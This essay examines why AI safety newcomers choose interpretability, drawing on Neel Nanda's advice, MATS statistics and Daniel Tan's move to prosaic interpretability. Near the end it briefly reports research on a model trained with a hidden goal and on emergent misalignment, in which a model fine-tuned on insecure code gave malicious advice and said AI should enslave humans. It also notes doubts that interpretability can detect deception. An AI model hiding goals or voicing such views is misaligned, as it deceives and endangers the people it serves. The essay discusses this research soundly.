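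None of this requires much computing power. Nanda also recommends using AI models as tutors, though he expected his advice on how to use them to become outdated quickly. A beginner can give a model a paper, explain a technique from it, and ask for criticism. Pretending that someone else wrote the explanation discourages flattery.

People apply to Nanda's MATS stream in much the same way, by doing research. According to the listing *Neel Nanda MATS Applications*, applicants in 2025 spent 12 to 20 hours on a research task and wrote up the results. About 32 would join a paid five-week online phase, and about 8 of those would go on to 12 weeks in Berkeley.

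### Choosing by trying

A recent graduate who already understood the alignment problem in outline asked Nanda whether to spend hours, days or weeks choosing an agenda before learning the basics of one.

Nanda said that trying the basics was one of the best ways to explore, and that a weekend project would teach people more about whether they wanted to do interpretability than a lot of reading and thinking. He thought it was valuable to understand the key recent papers in each area, but warned that newcomers often become so obsessed with finding the best thing to do that they forget to do anything. The graduate recognised the habit, having kept following links to articles that each recommended something different.

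This is good advice for anyone stuck at the choosing stage, but it suits some agendas much better than others. A newcomer can try a steering vector in a weekend, but in the same time would mostly learn that ELK is hard. Someone who samples agendas this way will tend to pick one that gives quick results, even without meaning to. Nanda partly allows for this by saying that trying things helps less for deciding which theory of change to believe.

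Nanda also tells beginners not to worry yet about research taste, which includes the ability to choose good problems. Taste takes a long time to learn, so he advises them to get a problem from a mentor or extend an existing paper. By the time they can judge which problems matter, they may have spent many months on interpretability. He does suggest that people who care about safety look at other areas, and names control and the supervision of very capable systems as more neglected.

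### The share of fellows at MATS

MATS has published figures on how many newcomers work on interpretability, though it has measured different things at different times.

| Period | Measure | Interpretability's share |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | Final projects | About 20%, counting only mechanistic interpretability |
| Winter 2023–24 | Final presentations | 52%, with mechanistic interpretability in 37% |
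| Winter 2023–24 | Fellows' research | 44% |
| Summer 2024 | Fellows' research, as planned | 35% |
| January 2026 | The programme then under way | 26% |

Interpretability took up the whole first day of the two-day symposium in winter 2023–24. Kidd gave the 44% and 35% figures in the comments on the retrospective by Rocket and colleagues. The last figure comes from his interview for Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, in which he put evaluations slightly ahead, at 27%. The interviewer had asked about mentors, so these shares may refer to mentors rather than fellows.

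MATS deliberately reduced interpretability's share for winter 2024–25 in favour of evaluations, oversight and control. That season, 87 researchers applied to be mentors and asked for 223 fellows in total, but MATS expected to take 80. Twelve advisers rated the applications. Filan and Kidd report in *MATS Mentor Selection* that relatively few of the interpretability researchers were accepted. Interpretability still had a somewhat larger share of fellows' places than of mentors, because some mentors take more fellows than others.

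The figures mainly show what MATS decided to offer. Suppose a programme has 100 places, 44 of them in interpretability, and far more good applicants than places in every area. It will fill all 44 whether 30% or 80% of its applicants prefer interpretability. A single mentor can also change the figures. Nanda took 10 of the 63 fellows in winter 2023–24, and without them interpretability's share of the cohort would have been about a third.

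### Rockets and careers

One writer on LessWrong compared interpretability to the American space programme. At its peak, the space race took 4.4% of the federal budget, which surprised the writer until a friend pointed out that landing a rocket on a particular part of the Moon takes much the same technology as landing one on a Soviet city. The scientists could believe they were working on a great voyage of discovery, while the government also had a military reason to fund them.

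The writer suspected that AI companies support interpretability for a similar reason. Engineers who can see inside a model may find what makes it inefficient and build a more powerful one. Newcomers also copy people who seem to be doing well, and interpretability researchers have more money, confidence and colleagues than those who do slow philosophy and mathematics. The writer advised newcomers to form their inside views away from these influences and to work backwards from what would prevent a disaster.

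The comparison has weak points. A commenter noted that less than half of the budget for the Moon landings went on launch vehicles, and that NASA tended to adapt existing military rockets. Another thought that nobody had yet used interpretability to make a major difference to AI capabilities, so companies had little commercial reason to favour it. This commenter's simpler explanation was that interpretability researchers can define a project clearly, make progress and find out quickly whether it is working. Most work that might help align superhuman AI, the commenter said, has none of these advantages and is "utterly soul grinding". The same commenter often accuses the field of studying what is easy rather than what matters, so this was hardly a defence of interpretability's popularity. Someone else, who had talked to many people entering the field, agreed that interpretability projects were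 cleaner, and added that interpretability sounds less weird to an academic.

Another commenter thought money did matter, because interpretability teaches skills that well-paid machine learning jobs require and companies know how to judge the work. A sceptic accepted that this might attract newcomers, but doubted that Google supported Nanda's MATS stream to recruit people for capabilities work. A different reader suggested that the causation might be reversed, with people who already have engineering experience choosing the agenda where they can use it. The original writer later said that interpretability being easy to understand was a real influence and might well be the main one.

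Interpretability does lead to jobs. Nanda reported in *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open (Due Aug 29)* that of the 50 junior researchers he had mentored, seven did interpretability research at leading AI companies and two others led teams at the UK government's AI Security Institute. More generally, employers have mostly wanted what Kidd calls iterators, who extend an existing line of experiments. He told Cognitive Revolution that hardly anyone hires "connectors", who turn theoretical arguments into new kinds of experiment, because the good ones are already well known and often lead organisations. A newcomer who wants to be hired therefore has a reason to join an established experimental agenda, whatever they think of the alternatives.

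Most MATS fellows seem to care about more than their careers. In winter 2023–24, mentors rated 85% of them at least 6 out of 10 for commitment to reducing risks from AI. A 5 meant a fellow might switch focus entirely if the work became too inconvenient. But a critic pointed out that many of those mentors worked at or closely with AI companies, and so might not notice if prestige drew a fellow to the same companies.

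Many people, including six of the seventeen specialists McLean interviewed, also favour interpretability because they have thought about it and believe it matters. The motives are hard to separate even in one person. Akash suggested that fellows want to join AI companies because they like the research there, and also choose that research because they want to join the companies.

### What applicants' first choices could show

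Applicants' interests are better evidence of what newcomers want than fellows' projects are, because applicants state them before MATS decides whom to admit. In spring 2024, Kidd reported that interpretability was the most popular area among both 1,331 applicants and 54 potential mentors.

Two years later, the situation was less clear. MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* gives figures for the experimental streams in summer 2026, excluding Nanda's, which chose its fellows separately.

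| Area | Streams | Applicants | Applicants for each stream on offer | Share wanted by at least one stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 8 | 604 | 76 | 6.8% |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 11 | 699 | 64 | 8.6% |
| Control and oversight | 13 | 627 | 48 | 9.4% |

Newcomers may go where the places are, or they may prefer interpretability regardless, and the MATS applicant figures fit both explanations. After MATS cut interpretability's share of places, it fell behind the other two areas in total applicants, which fits the first. But competition for each remaining place also seems to have increased, as we would expect if newcomers preferred interpretability. It had the most applicants for its number of streams, and the smallest share of its applicants were wanted by any stream. Opinions about interpretability had also changed in the meantime.

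The competition also shows that an agenda can be hard to join even if it is easy to learn. Mathematical ability predicted success with interpretability streams much more strongly than with other streams.

Application counts don't distinguish people whose first choice is interpretability from those who add it as a fallback. Applicants who reach the last stage of MATS can apply to as many streams as they like within the tracks that admitted them to that stage. Each of the three areas attracted more than half of the 1,059 people who got that far, so many must have applied to more than one.

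First choices would be more informative, since each applicant can put only one agenda first. MATS already asks applicants to rank streams and has published how often they got their first choice, but not which agendas they put first.

Even a list of first choices would include people who chose interpretability for the jobs or for a famous mentor. To separate the motives, MATS could ask applicants which agenda they would choose if all of them offered the same pay, mentoring and chance of a job. The answers would be hypothetical, but if interpretability lost most of its support, that would suggest that careers and mentors attracted people more than the work itself. If it kept its support, researchers would still have to find out whether people thought it was important or just easier to start.

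### When the agenda changes

A clear way in can lead to work that the field is about to abandon. Nanda warns that interpretability has fads. A line of research becomes popular for a year or so, researchers find its limits, and most of them move on. Someone learning from the published papers may not notice that they have.

His most recent example is the sparse autoencoder, a second neural network that breaks a model's activations into many parts, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hoped each part would correspond to a concept people could recognise. Nanda had worked on papers about the method himself. As of September 2025 he still considered it useful, but thought too many people were making small improvements to it.

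In *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability*, Daniel Tan (2024) describes joining this fad and leaving it. A paper had convinced him that sparse autoencoders would finally let researchers understand language models from end to end. He built a tool for the method at a hackathon, then worked on extending it during the training phase of Nanda's MATS stream. The results showed some promise but were mediocre. He also looked for the mechanism that makes a small Google model refuse requests but found little of interest.

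After six months he decided to stop. He wanted to know what a model's goals and beliefs are, and the field seemed stuck on much smaller questions. In his view, the most interesting mechanism anyone had found in a language model was still the one GPT-2 Small uses to identify who receives something. Given the text "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary". Researchers couldn't agree on what the basic parts of a model were. Companies were also combining models with tools and other software, so a single network was becoming a smaller part of the systems people used.

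Tan also blamed his poor self-management, mediocre research taste and lack of good mentors, but he thought his biggest problem was motivation, because he didn't enjoy working on the basic methods. This makes his case weaker evidence against the agenda, since someone better suited to it might have made more progress. He felt conflicted about leaving just as others were becoming more optimistic.

Nanda lost faith in much the same ambition but stayed. He had once studied the parameters of a small network that did modular addition (the arithmetic of a clock face) and discovered that it had learned an elegant method based on trigonometry. This made him think researchers might eventually understand everything important inside a model. By 2025 he considered complete understanding basically doomed. Models seemed to have some structure that people could follow and an enormous number of minor rules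 of thumb that they couldn't, any of which might hide something dangerous.

He told 80,000 Hours that he had gone from seeing a low chance that interpretability would be "an incredibly big deal" to a high chance that it would be a medium one. An experiment by Anthropic researchers encouraged him. They trained a model to have a hidden goal and challenged several teams to find it. Most succeeded, and a team with a sparse autoencoder won. He had also become enthusiastic about probes, a much older and simpler technique that checks whether a model's activations contain a particular piece of information, such as that a request is harmful. Probes take so little compute that they can run every time someone uses a model. But he no longer expected interpretability to guarantee that a model isn't deceiving people, and doubted that anything else could.

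His MATS stream changed accordingly. In summer 2026 he offered fellows whatever method suited the problem, including reading a model's written reasoning without looking inside the model. Tan's new approach, which he calls prosaic interpretability, also starts from experiments and does without a strong theory of how networks work. The two men now describe rather similar research, although Tan says he left mechanistic interpretability and the other man still leads a team named after it. However, a newcomer who joined because they wanted guarantees would now be working towards a different goal. Because the name covers more than it used to, the falling share at MATS may also understate how many newcomers are doing this kind of work.

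### Experience that carries over

Tan had already secured a place with Owain Evans, another MATS mentor, when he announced that he was leaving. He became a co-author of *Emergent Misalignment*, which MATS lists among the research connected with that cohort. The researchers trained a model to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave malicious advice and asserted that AI should enslave humans, even in conversations unrelated to code.

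Some of what Tan took with him is clear from his account, though he doesn't list it. He most enjoyed testing other people's interpretability claims, and he noted that this kind of work exists elsewhere too. He had also practised running experiments on language models and learned which questions kept him interested. His work on extending sparse autoencoders, and the theory behind it, was less useful to him. Interpretability researchers later studied emergent misalignment too, and one group traced it to parts of a model associated with film villains, so even the specialised tools were useful for the new subject.

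The best reply to the writer who compared interpretability to rockets is that, even if people choose it for poor reasons, it gives them quick practice in designing an experiment, doubting the result and writing it up. Nanda thinks that good public research is the best credential a newcomer can have, with or without a PhD. Someone who spends six months this way and then moves to another experimental agenda has lost much less than six months. The practice would help them less in agent foundations, where they would still have most of the mathematics to learn.

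The experience is also useful for making AI more capable, which is why the critics worry about it. In 2024, Kidd reported that 3.7% of the MATS alumni who answered a survey said they were working on capabilities. That share is small, but it combines fellows from every agenda and excludes anyone who didn't reply, so we can't tell from it whether people who trained in interpretability were more likely to move into capabilities work.
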